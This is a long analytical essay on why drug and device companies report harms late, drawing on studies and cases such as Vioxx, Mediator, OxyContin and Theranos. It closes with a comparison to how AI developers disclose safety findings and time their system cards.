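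In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied the earlier law, FDAAA, using company drug projects from 2002 to 2012. They found that after the law, companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones. To separate the law's effect from that of other events, such as the financial crisis, they compared diseases by the share of trials that companies ran. Universities had been registering their trials since 2005 because journal editors required it for publication, so FDAAA should have revealed the most new information about diseases where companies ran most of the trials. Suspensions rose more in those diseases.

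Hsu and colleagues think companies were learning from each other's failures. As expected, companies short of money reacted most, because they can least afford a doomed trial. But companies had few posted results to learn from in those years. Until 2017 the law exempted drugs that the FDA hadn't approved, which account for most failures, and a 2011 analysis that Kao cites found results for 22% of 5,600 trials two years after they ended. Companies may have learned more from the newly public designs of other companies' trials than from the outcomes, or something else may have changed in the same diseases.

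Whatever the cause, companies don't seem to have dropped projects at random. Their investment became more closely tied to how promising their opportunities were, and patients had fewer serious side effects from the drugs of the companies most exposed to the law. Hsu and colleagues calculated that if the diseases where drug development grew slowly had received as much investment as the others, patients would have gained 7.6 million years of healthy life, a reduction of about 8% in the burden of those diseases. They also linked safer drugs to a reduction of about 9% in the burden of a different group of diseases. Both figures come from comparing groups of diseases that differ in many ways, so subtracting one from the other would give a false impression of precision.

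The law may also have made companies more willing to list their shares. Hsu and colleagues cite research finding that more drug companies went public after FDAAA, and a study by Capkun and others finding that the law narrowed the gap between what companies and investors knew. Once all companies have to show their results to competitors, they reveal less extra information by listing. Later comparisons of listed and unlisted companies must therefore consider that reporting laws may have changed which companies chose to list.

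The economists' trade-off is mainly about whether drugs work, and it changes when a trial finds serious harm. If a company posts a trial with several liver failures, a competitor may stop testing a similar drug. In the model, the competitor saves the cost of a trial. In reality, stopping may also save some of its patients' lives, and a 407-day delay in posting the result could lead to deaths.

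## Reports of harm that reach the regulator late

A company has up to a year to post a trial's results, but it must tell the FDA about some injuries within days. Each injury report includes the date the company says it learned of the harm, so researchers can directly measure how long the company took to report it, provided the date is right.

### How a harm becomes a report

Patients and doctors are usually the first to notice a side effect. They can tell the FDA themselves, but most tell the company. In 2013, only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports went straight to the agency (Andrews, 2015, *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*).

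For a drug on sale, the company must send an *expedited report* if a harm is serious and unexpected. Serious harms include death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. A harm is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it, or mentions only a milder form. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives the example of liver tissue dying when the label warns only of raised liver enzymes. The company generally has to report the harm whether or not it thinks the drug caused it. If the harm occurred in a study, though, the company has to send an expedited report only if it concludes that the drug may have caused the harm.

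Different rules apply to drugs still in trials (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*) and to medical devices (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*).

| What happened | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, unexpected harm to a user of a drug on sale | 15 days | When the company first receives the information |
| Serious, unexpected harm in a trial, with evidence that the drug caused it | 15 days | When the company determines that the harm qualifies |
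| The same, if fatal or life-threatening | 7 days | When the company first receives the information |
| Death or serious injury that a device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one | 30 days | When the manufacturer becomes aware of it |

A single case of liver injury in a trial can count as evidence against the drug, so the hypothetical migraine drug company would have had a week to tell the FDA about the two cases of liver failure.

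Suppose a patient dies on 1 March after taking a drug that is already on sale. Her doctor writes to the company, which receives the letter on 10 April. The letter doesn't reach the safety department until 2 May, and the FDA receives the report on 12 May. The detection lag is 40 days and the disclosure lag is 32, so the report is 17 days past the 15-day deadline. But the company fills in the date of receipt itself. If it enters 2 May, the report appears to have taken 10 days, within the deadline.

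The detection lag can be far longer than in this example. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the whole period from the start of a side effect to the report's arrival at the FDA. For previously unknown side effects of three drugs, the median was between 173 and 328 days. After the FDA issued advisories about those side effects, the median fell to between 16 and 87 days. Doctors presumably recognise a side effect sooner after a warning, so a late warning probably delays later reports too.

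Anyone can search the reports. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database that publishes them in real time, whereas the old drug database released them quarterly. The FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* found 32.8 million reports on drugs and related products in the new database on 11 March, of which 8.8% involved a death.

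These counts are hard to interpret. The device database doesn't record how many people used a product, publicity prompts extra reports, and one harm may appear twice, according to *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, which used the database. An investor who finds 20 deaths can't tell whether that is a lot. Andrews describes such a case, which The New York Times had reported. Questcor, which made an expensive drug for a rare form of epilepsy in infants, had forwarded reports to the FDA that included 20 deaths in 2013, but didn't mention them as a risk in its SEC filings. The children were very ill, so the drug may have had nothing to do with their deaths.

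### One drug report in ten

In 2015 Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic published the main study of late expedited reports, in JAMA Internal Medicine. They examined 1,613,079 reports that the FDA received between 2004 and June 2014, and counted a report as late if it arrived more than 15 days after the date the company said it received the information. According to Healio (2015), 160,383 reports (9.94%) were late. About half of the late reports arrived within 90 days, but 2.47% of all reports took more than 180 days.

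Companies were slower to report deaths than other harms. They were late with 11.75% of reports involving a death, compared with 9.29% of other reports. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the reports. If companies had been as punctual with deaths as with other harms, about 32,000 reports of deaths would have been late instead of 40,464. The gap was proportionally wider for long delays. According to Andrews, almost 6% of reports involving a death took more than 90 days, compared with 4% of the rest.

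Companies may take more care over a death, which might excuse a report that arrives on day 20 instead of day 15, but hardly explains one that arrives after six months. Karaca-Mandic herself told the Minnesota Daily, in *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*, that an investigation can take longer than 15 days. A Tufts University researcher quoted by BioPharma Dive argued that speed shouldn't come before accuracy. But companies are supposed to send what they have within 15 days and add the results of their investigation later.

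The study doesn't show whether a few companies caused most of the delay, a question the researchers left to later work, according to the Star Tribune. They think they underestimated the problem, because a company can avoid the deadline by classing a harm as less than serious or by entering a later date of receipt. The FDA has sent companies letters complaining of both. The data contain only reports that eventually arrived, so they leave out any death that a company never reported.

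### Device reports arrive in batches

Alexander Everhart and colleagues published a similar study of medical devices in The BMJ in March 2025. They examined all 4,432,548 initial reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA's device database, MAUDE, between September 2019 and December 2022. They counted a report as late if it arrived more than 30 days after the manufacturer's stated date of notification.

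According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had a missing or impossible date, such as a notification date later than the report itself. These reports make up more than half of the over 1.2 million that the press release counts as missing the deadline, though some may have been on time. The number known to be late is 600,497.

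| Type of report | Total | Known to be late |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 13,587 | 1,004 (7%) |
| Injuries | 1,552,268 | 198,051 (13%) |
| Malfunctions | 2,866,693 | 401,442 (14%) |

Device makers therefore reported a smaller share of deaths late than of other events, the reverse of what Ma and colleagues found for drugs. This counts against the idea that companies generally delay reporting their worst news the most. The evidence isn't conclusive, because manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, as MedTech Dive notes, and because the reports without usable dates may be distributed unevenly. Also, among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices.

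Three of the 3,028 manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). All three are publicly traded, but they are also very large. A company that sells more devices will have more harms to report, so we can't tell from these percentages which companies were slowest.

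Late reports also tended to arrive together. A single glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them, or about 42,000. Its maker had been sending other reports on time, then submitted all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Everhart told AHCJ, in *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), that manufacturers may have been holding back the information, though "maybe not in a nefarious way".

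Becton Dickinson, for example, went back through 2 million service records dating from 2018 after an FDA inspection in March 2020 and reported the problems it found, a spokesman told MedTech Dive. He said the company had not been holding back customer complaints. If so, part of the delay came from its failure to read its own records, which is closer to slow detection than to deliberate silence. The company also looks bad in the study partly because it entered early dates. If it had dated the reports from the end of its review, many would have counted as on time.

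Philips's delay is harder to excuse. In 2021 the company recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists at ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports of harm before it notified the FDA.

### Warnings on a Friday

When enough reports point to the same danger, the FDA may publish a safety alert. Few people follow the news closely at the end of the week, so Diestre, Barber and Santaló (2020) asked in *The Friday Effect* whether alerts published on Fridays are less useful. They studied 441 alerts from 1999 to 2016, a period when the FDA published more alerts on Fridays than on any other day.

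People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media than alerts issued on other weekdays, and news outlets published 23% to 66% fewer articles about them. The researchers compared side effects reported to the FDA before and after each alert. They estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce reported side effects by 9% to 12% and reported deaths by 22% to 36%.

Diestre argues that the FDA would do better to hold a Friday alert until the following week. The estimates support this, if they are right. Even if the benefit lasted only a month, cutting side effects by 9% to 12% would prevent about three days' worth of them, and cutting deaths by 22% to 36% would prevent seven to eleven days' worth. Waiting from Friday to Monday would add at most three days' worth of each.

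Those estimates are surprisingly large for a difference of a few days, and nobody assigned the alerts to days at random, so Friday alerts may have concerned different kinds of danger. In a Medscape article that Awesome Capital reposted as *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022), the Yale researcher Joseph Ross accepts that the effect is real but thinks the day matters much less than whether there is an alert at all. Prescribing software and professional guidelines eventually include the warning whatever day it came out. The effect did shrink over longer periods, as we would expect if Friday's news spreads more slowly.

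A Friday alert benefits the company selling the drug, because doctors and patients cut back on the drug less than they do after alerts on other days. Companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to have an alert released on a Friday. About a third of their alerts came out on that day, compared with the fifth expected if alerts were spread evenly over the working week.

The FDA publishes the alerts, so companies can't choose the day, but they may influence it, for example by how quickly they agree to new label wording. Another possible explanation is that companies that lobby are also likely to be bigger and to sell more widely used drugs, and the agency may have its own reasons for taking until the end of the week to issue alerts about such drugs. Diestre and colleagues say they can't tell whether the companies or the FDA knew about the effect. The FDA says it issues alerts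 as soon as it has the information. Diestre's quick look at more recent alerts suggested that Friday alerts had become less common.

If companies do choose Fridays to release bad news, they probably hope to avoid doctors' attention more than investors'. Sarepta announced a second patient's death on a Sunday, and its shares still fell 42% the next day.

### Vioxx

The FDA and investors both learned fairly quickly of the first bad result for Merck's painkiller Vioxx, even though the drug is the standard example of a company hiding a deadly side effect.

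Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that it was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took one drug or the other. The patients on Vioxx had roughly half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

Merck learned of the results in March 2000. Within weeks it issued a press release that said the naproxen group had fewer blood-clot problems and suggested that naproxen had protected patients as aspirin does. It also gave the data to the FDA. The journal article in November reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. Merck and its co-authors later explained that the other three had happened after the cut-off date for heart problems. That date was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems, so the article counted the drug's benefits for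 longer than its harms. The FDA had received the other three cases before publication, and they became public at an advisory meeting in February 2001.

The naproxen theory was possible because the trial had no placebo group. But for naproxen alone to explain the result, it would have had to prevent 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%, far more than aspirin does. With so few cases, a combination of some protection from naproxen, some harm from Vioxx and chance could also explain the result. Merck mostly presented the reassuring explanation. In May 2001 it issued a press release claiming that Vioxx had a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", which the FDA called "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter that September. The label didn't include the VIGOR heart findings until April 2002, two years after Merck learned of them.

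Merck's conduct over two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems is harder to defend. Two researchers who had served as experts for people suing the company later found in its internal documents that a Merck analysis of April 2001 had counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among those assigned to a placebo. In July the company gave the FDA a count of 29 against 17, which left out patients who died more than two weeks after they stopped taking the drug. Merck denied misleading the agency, and either method of counting can be legitimate. But Merck chose which analysis to send, and the FDA first saw the one with the smaller difference.

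The naproxen theory failed in September 2004. In a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, patients taking it had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those taking a placebo, which can't protect the heart. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September, about a week after learning of the result. Its shares fell 27% that day, from $45.07 to $33, cutting the company's value by about $27 billion. Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, around 11% of Merck's sales.

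Merck argued that it had tested the drug extensively, disclosed VIGOR, believed its explanation of the results and acted within days once a placebo trial contradicted it. It paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the patients' lawsuits without admitting fault, and later $830 million to settle with shareholders. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* includes Vioxx among four drugs whose makers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to inform the FDA and doctors. But Merck pleaded guilty only to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The claims about heart safety were part of a civil settlement.

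Expedited reports could hardly have exposed this danger. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so each one seemed unrelated to the drug, and only a comparison between groups of patients could reveal the excess. The current rule for trials, which dates from 2010, requires companies to report such a comparison when it shows more harm among patients on the drug. But the 15 days allowed for reporting start when the company determines that the finding qualifies, so a company can delay the deadline by putting off the comparison.

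### Who starts the clock

The duty to report gets a lot of bad news to the regulator. According to the companies' own dates, nine in ten expedited reports on drugs arrived within 15 days, while sponsors met the one-year deadline for only 41% of trial results. Forwarding one doctor's letter is much easier than writing up a trial, and it seldom threatens the share price. We should expect worse compliance where a company has to interpret its own data and the answer could end a product.

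Device law is meant to limit the company's control over the starting date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer counts as aware of a harm as soon as any of its employees is, so it can't wait for the news to reach a senior manager. But the manufacturer still enters the date, and in almost one device report in six the date was missing or impossible. Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to require a date and to publish a list of manufacturers that often report late.

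Companies would take a greater risk by giving false dates if the regulator had a second record to check. Hospitals have ten working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused, according to CustomsMobile's *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. The agency can then compare the hospital's date with the manufacturer's. Ma suggests encouraging patients and doctors to report drug side effects directly to the FDA, which would also give the agency a second record.

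Penalties deter late reporting less than they appear to. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to report, and *Drug Industry's Unacceptable Delays in Reporting Adverse Events To the FDA* (2015), in the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, urged the agency to make an example of the worst offenders. But withdrawing approval would take a useful drug away from patients because of its maker's reporting failures, so companies have little reason to expect it. The agency also needs staff to catch late reports, and in February 2025 the government laid off about 180 people from the FDA's device centre, though it later rehired some of them.

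Everhart and colleagues would prefer insurance claims and health records to include which device each patient received, so that the FDA could look for harms itself. The agency could then notice a cluster of injuries without waiting for the manufacturer to report it. This would work only for products on sale, because the company running the trials holds most of the data before approval.

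## Do unlisted companies behave any better?

Merck, GSK and Sarepta were all listed companies when they were slow to report a bad finding, and so were the three device makers that sent the FDA more than half of its late reports. Blaming the stock market would require knowing how unlisted companies behave in the same situation, and most of the research can't show this. Kothari and colleagues, for example, inferred delay from share prices, and unlisted companies have no daily share price.

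Listed drug companies also differ from unlisted ones in other ways that affect reporting. They are generally larger and run more of the late trials in which rare harms show up, so they have more bad findings that they could report late. More people also watch them. Suppose listed and unlisted companies hide the same number of findings, but journalists and lawyers eventually uncover half of those at listed companies and a tenth of those at unlisted ones. Listed companies would then account for five out of every six known cases.

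### A fair test

Comparing a company's reporting before and after it lists does not isolate the effect of listing. Companies choose when to list, often after a promising result, and they spend the money they raise on bigger trials. If a company hides more bad findings after listing, it may just have more of them.

Companies that tried to list and failed make a better comparison group, provided they failed for reasons unrelated to their drugs. Citeline's *Unsuccessful IPOs* reports that 54 life-science companies registered for a listing in 1997 and that 11 of them withdrew because of the price or a lack of interest. But some of the 11 may have failed because investors had spotted a problem with the drug.

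The economist Shai Bernstein addressed this problem in a 2015 study of patents. A company that files to list is more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index falls in the following two months, whatever the state of its own research. Researchers can therefore compare companies that filed just before the market fell with those that filed just before it rose.

Nobody seems to have done this for safety findings, and it would be difficult. One of the 11 companies, Apollon, had only $2 million in cash when it withdrew, and Wyeth, a drug company with a listed parent, later bought it. The sample would also be small. At the 1997 rate, ten years of attempted listings would produce about 110 withdrawals. If one in ten of those companies later had a serious safety finding, researchers would have about 11 findings to study.

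### The few direct comparisons

Very few studies compare listed and unlisted companies directly, and none seem to cover late injury reports or halted trials. The clearest comparison is the FDA's study of refuse-to-file letters, in which listed US companies disclosed 33% of their letters and unlisted ones disclosed 3%.

Aghamolla and Thakor (2021), in *Do mandatory disclosure requirements for private firms increase the propensity of going public?*, also found that listed companies made more disclosures about individual drug projects than unlisted ones did before FDAAA made results posting compulsory in 2007. Both groups disclosed more after the law, but disclosures by unlisted companies rose more sharply, closing much of the gap. The disclosures counted include good news as well as bad, so the difference doesn't show that listed companies were more open about harm.

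Unlisted companies appear to do better in one study of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 medical devices that use AI, such as software that reads scans. Makers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Listed companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. That is about one recall for every three devices from listed companies and one for every 30 from unlisted ones. After the researchers adjusted for clinical testing, medical specialty and date of clearance, the odds of at least one recall were still 5.9 times as high for a listed company's device.

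Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch products too early. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from unlisted companies had no reported clinical testing, compared with 77.7% of those from established listed companies and 96.9% of those from smaller listed ones. But a company recalls a device only after somebody notices a fault and the company acts on it, so listed companies' higher recall rate may partly reflect better detection or more honesty.

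The kind of device also matters. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Big listed companies presumably make more of the devices with hardware, and Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this. In the most extreme case, where listed companies made all the devices with hardware, the odds of a recall would be about 3.5 times as high for their devices as for those of unlisted companies, even if listing itself had no effect. That is lower than Lee and colleagues' estimate of 5.9, but within its margin of error (2.4 to 14.6).

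Boehringer Ingelheim, the largest unlisted drug company, appears to have posted 804 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2014, only 72 of which had started that year, according to *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024). Companies often add old studies like this after changing their disclosure policy. If Boehringer did so, it had left hundreds of studies off the registry despite having no share price, though the law may not have required it to post all of them.

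### Large and small companies

Several studies compare companies by size, which is easier to measure. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) checked the main results of phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov for signs that companies were hiding failed trials or tampering with their data. If companies hide results that narrowly miss statistical significance, the number of posted results should jump at the threshold. Adda and colleagues found a clear jump only in phase 3 trials run by companies outside the ten largest.

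Their other test compared the two phases. In company trials, 45.7% of phase 2 results were significant, compared with 70.6% in phase 3. At universities and government agencies, the rate was about 35% in both phases. Companies tend to drop a drug after a poor phase 2 trial, so we would expect the surviving drugs to do better in phase 3, which could explain some of the suspicious-looking rise. To allow for this, the researchers matched trials of the same drug for the same disease and estimated how often companies went on to phase 3 after a given phase 2 result.

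| Companies running the trials | Rise in significant results from phase 2 to phase 3 | Part that dropping weak drugs doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest by revenue | 21.9 percentage points | 3.4 points (could be chance) |
| All others | 25.8 percentage points | 18.4 points |

The ten largest drug companies are all listed, so having a daily share price evidently doesn't lead every company to hide failures. But the other group mixes listed biotechnology firms with unlisted ones, so the study can't show which kind caused the excess. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose. CenterWatch's *Smaller Biopharmas Lagging Behind Big Firms in Trial Transparency, Study Finds* describes a study of 42 companies that also found that smaller ones were less open about their trials.

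Some of the 18.4 points may have an innocent explanation. The method assumes that a drug's phase 3 result will be about as statistically strong as the result of a similar phase 2 trial. But phase 3 trials usually have more patients, which makes a real benefit easier to detect. If smaller companies enlarge their trials more than big ones do, they will get significant results more often even if they are honest. The study also covers only each trial's main outcome, which is usually whether the drug works, so it provides little evidence about hidden side effects.

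### Listing because secrecy has gone

Aghamolla and Thakor also tested whether FDAAA made companies more willing to list, since those that had to post their trial results anyway gave up less secrecy by listing. They studied 1,264 unlisted drug companies between 2004 and 2009. FDAAA covered only trials in phase 2 or later, so it should have had the most effect on companies with many drugs at that stage. The average listing rate rose from 2.5% before the law to 4.6% after it among the tenth of companies with the largest share of such drugs, but stayed at 1.6% among the tenth with the smallest share. The increase came mainly from companies that had disclosed little before the law and those with many competitors, as we would expect if companies had been staying unlisted to keep information secret.

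Only 53 of the companies listed, so Aghamolla and Thakor looked for the same effect in Germany. German law already required unlisted companies to publish their accounts, but only 5% to 10% did so. In 2006 Germany introduced central enforcement and escalating fines, and within two years more than 90% complied. German companies then became more likely to list than unlisted companies elsewhere in the EU.

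Some of the drug companies that listed after FDAAA had therefore been secretive before the law. If they still disclose less than other listed companies, anyone making a simple comparison would wrongly attribute this to the stock market.

Companies that listed because of the law also started fewer drug projects of their own, suspended more, and bought safer, later-stage drugs from others. Aghamolla and Thakor argue that scattered shareholders can't easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers avoid projects that might fail. The same fear of blame could tempt managers to hide a failure, but the study didn't measure that.

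### Mediator

The French drug company Servier, which Reuters describes as unlisted, sold the diabetes drug Mediator in France from 1976 to 2009. Doctors also prescribed it widely for weight loss. The body turns part of it into norfenfluramine, which can damage heart valves.

Servier had good reason to suspect this, because two of its appetite suppressants produced the same substance. American Home Products, a listed company, sold those drugs in the US. It withdrew them in September 1997, about two months after doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported valve disease in 24 women who had taken one of them. Servier withdrew them too, but kept Mediator on sale for another 12 years. The difference may be due more to regulators than to listing, since the FDA had asked American Home Products to withdraw the drugs.

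The law firm Allen & Overy dates the first warnings about Mediator to the 1990s. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the scandal came to light only after a doctor raised the alarm in 2007. The drug may have killed up to 1,800 people according to Medical Xpress, or between 1,500 and 2,100 according to Allen & Overy.

WHDH reported that more than 6,500 people joined the case against Servier, which argued that it hadn't known about the dangers. In 2021 a Paris court convicted it of manslaughter and aggravated deception, acquitted it of fraud and fined it €2.7 million. In 2023 the appeal court found it guilty on every charge, including fraud and improperly obtaining permission to sell the drug, according to Prescrire's *Mediator° disaster* (2024). Because of the fraud conviction, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) ordered Servier's companies to pay health insurers about €415.6 million, compared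 with about €9 million in criminal fines. Servier said it would appeal again.

### OxyContin

Purdue Pharma, owned by the Sackler family, launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. The tablets release the drug slowly, and the FDA let Purdue state on the label that this was believed to make abuse less likely. Purdue also trained its sales staff to say that the drug was hard to extract for injection. In 2007, when an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misleading marketing, Purdue admitted that its own study had recovered about 68% of the opioid from a tablet.

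Purdue's executives told Congress that they first learned in 2000 of widespread abuse, but federal prosecutors concluded in a 2006 memo that the company had known of significant abuse in the first years after the launch. The memo stayed confidential until The New York Times reported on it in 2018, so the government also kept a finding from the public for 12 years.

The guilty plea cost Purdue about $600 million. OxyContin had brought in almost $1.1 billion in 2000 alone, up from $48 million in 1996. The Sacklers could profit from those sales without a stock market by taking money directly out of the company. They took more than $10 billion between 2008 and 2017, part of which went to taxes.

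### Theranos

Theranos, an unlisted company, claimed that it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It began testing customers at Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. Its own device could handle only about a dozen kinds of test, and the company ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. Early in 2014 an employee, Tyler Shultz, told the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, that the device was failing quality checks. The public learned of the problems in October 2015 from The Wall Street Journal. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from the device, some of which doctors had used to treat patients.

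Theranos raised more than $700 million from investors, and the price they paid for shares in 2014 valued the company at about $9 billion. But the shares didn't trade on an exchange, so short sellers couldn't bet against the company. At listed companies, short sellers sometimes uncover problems that other investors have missed.

The company had also avoided most FDA review, because the agency generally didn't examine tests that a laboratory developed and ran itself. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. Another jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both groups.

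### Share prices, profits and outside checks

Servier, Purdue and Theranos show that an unlisted company can hide serious harm for years. These cases are famous because they were extreme, so they don't show how often unlisted companies do this.

Listed companies disclosed more than unlisted ones in both comparisons of disclosure, the opposite of what we would expect if share prices were the main reason companies hide bad findings. Managers may still hide bad news to protect the share price, since those who kept quiet about a bad quarter also tended to sell more of their own shares. But a listing also brings analysts, filing duties and shareholder lawsuits, and the comparisons measure only the combined effect.

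Another possibility is that any large financial stake can lead companies to stay silent. Purdue and Servier both had profitable drugs to protect. Kao found that competition also made companies less likely to report trial results. *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?* (Capkun, Lou and colleagues, 2023) found that companies were less likely to post a trial's results when competitors had posted more results from closely related trials, and that this tendency was stronger where more trials were competing. However, the ten largest drug companies have billions at stake and looked the least suspicious in Adda and colleagues' tests, so money can't be the whole explanation.

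The third explanation is that companies hide findings when nobody outside can check. The best evidence for this comes from the Final Rule. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies released more results from failed trials after the rule took effect in 2017. *Mandatory Disclosure of Innovation Failure and VC Investment* (Gu, 2025) found that listed companies also began to announce significantly more failed trials in press releases and SEC filings. The rule didn't require them to tell investors anything, so they had probably been keeping some failures quiet when the registry wasn't going to reveal them.

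Gu also tested whether the venture capital funds that finance unlisted start-ups hear about failures privately. When a company posted a failed trial, start-ups with a different approach to the same disease became 3.1 percentage points more likely to attract venture capital, an increase of about 46%. Before the rule, investment in comparable start-ups didn't rise significantly after the many trials that ended without a reported outcome, so specialist investors apparently hadn't heard about these failures through their contacts. Investors may know more about the companies they own, but Theranos's investors didn't find out about its problems in time.

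Having a regulator isn't enough. France's medicines agency was responsible for monitoring Mediator, and in 2021 the Paris court fined it €303,000 for acting too slowly. The people who exposed Mediator and Theranos had evidence that the companies didn't control. In the Mediator case, a doctor had her own patients' records, and at Theranos, laboratory staff had seen the failed tests.

The evidence for the second and third explanations is stronger because researchers have seen companies change their behaviour when competition increased or the posting rules tightened. Nobody has comparable evidence of how companies' reporting of harm changes when they join a stock market.

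## How AI safety findings differ from trial results

Outside checks seem to do more than anything else to get drug companies' bad findings reported. AI developers face fewer such checks, which alone would suggest longer delays. But a dangerous ability can make an AI model more valuable, whereas finding that a drug causes liver failure would not raise its maker's share price. The drug evidence therefore applies better to some AI findings than to others.

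### Tests that outsiders can't see

The FDA reads a trial plan before the first patient gets the drug, and most later-phase trials have a registry entry showing that they exist. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to test for, how much effort to put in and when to stop, and they have no registry for listing tests beforehand.

Whether a developer finds a dangerous capability depends heavily on how many times it tests for it. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network, but only once in 100 attempts. A developer that lets it try 10 times has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while one that lets it try 500 times has a chance of over 99%. Both can truthfully say that they tested the model for hacking, but the first will probably report that it found nothing, so light testing lengthens the detection lag even when no one conceals anything.

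In Dye's model, a company can withhold a finding because outsiders aren't sure whether it has one. Without a registry, few people outside an AI developer know which tests it has run, so it should be able to withhold more findings than a drug company can.

That advantage shrinks when the model goes on sale, because the developer then faces two checks that don't apply to unreleased models. First, anyone with access to the model can test it on a few hundred hacking problems in an afternoon, which is far quicker than repeating a rival's 3,000-patient trial. A developer that hides what a released model can do therefore risks being found out. Second, readers of system cards have come to expect results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they notice when these are missing, much as Japanese investors would notice a missing forecast.

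### A deadline that starts at release

A drug company has a year from the primary completion date to post its results. AI testing has no equivalent completion date, because developers test a model, train it further and test it again. Outsiders can see only the release date, so they judge a developer by whether it publishes the system card with the model.

The best-known late model card came from Google, a listed company. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page card 22 days later. The company had called the release experimental and said a card would follow when the model became generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking a promise made at an AI summit in 2024. Several unlisted developers did no better at publishing model cards in 2025.

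| Release in 2025 | Developer's status then | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, 2 February | Unlisted | 23 days later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Listed | 22 days later |
| Meta's Llama 4, 5 April | Listed | Same day, but brief on dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April | Unlisted | None; OpenAI said it wasn't a frontier model |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 22 May | Unlisted | Same day |
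| xAI's Grok 4, 9 July | Unlisted | 42 days later |

Some of these cases are well known only because somebody complained, so they don't give a fair average. Still, the unlisted developers' reporting times ranged from the same day to never, a much wider spread than any visible difference between listed and unlisted developers.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI models, called frontier models, to publish a report by the time they deploy a new one. In February, OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards on the days they released GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and Google published a card with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google, the only one of the three listed on the stock market, no longer clearly differed from the other two in when it published its reports.

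The measure itself is weak, though. If a developer discovers in March that a model can attack power stations, and releases the model with a full system card in September, the card counts as on time even though the public learns of the danger six months after the developer did. At least since 2017, a drug company can't postpone its deadline for posting trial results by not selling the drug. An AI developer can postpone its system card by delaying the model's release, and may be using the model for its own work in the meantime.

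### No approval to wait for

Jia, in *The LLM Public Offering*, contrasts drugs, which need FDA approval, with frontier AI, which has no comparable gatekeeper. Drug companies have to submit their data before they can sell a drug, so the regulator eventually gets a chance to see what they found. AI developers mostly have no such obligation, which makes it easier for them to delay reporting a bad finding. But they also have less reason to delay, because a developer that reports that its model is good at hacking can often sell the model the same day.

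AI developers had more to fear from the government in 2026 than before. In June, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control, Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company later listed the possible return of such controls among its business risks, along with a White House framework for models awaiting deployment. The company also warned that its public positions on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Other developers have a reason to talk less about danger if the government might single out the one that talks about it most.

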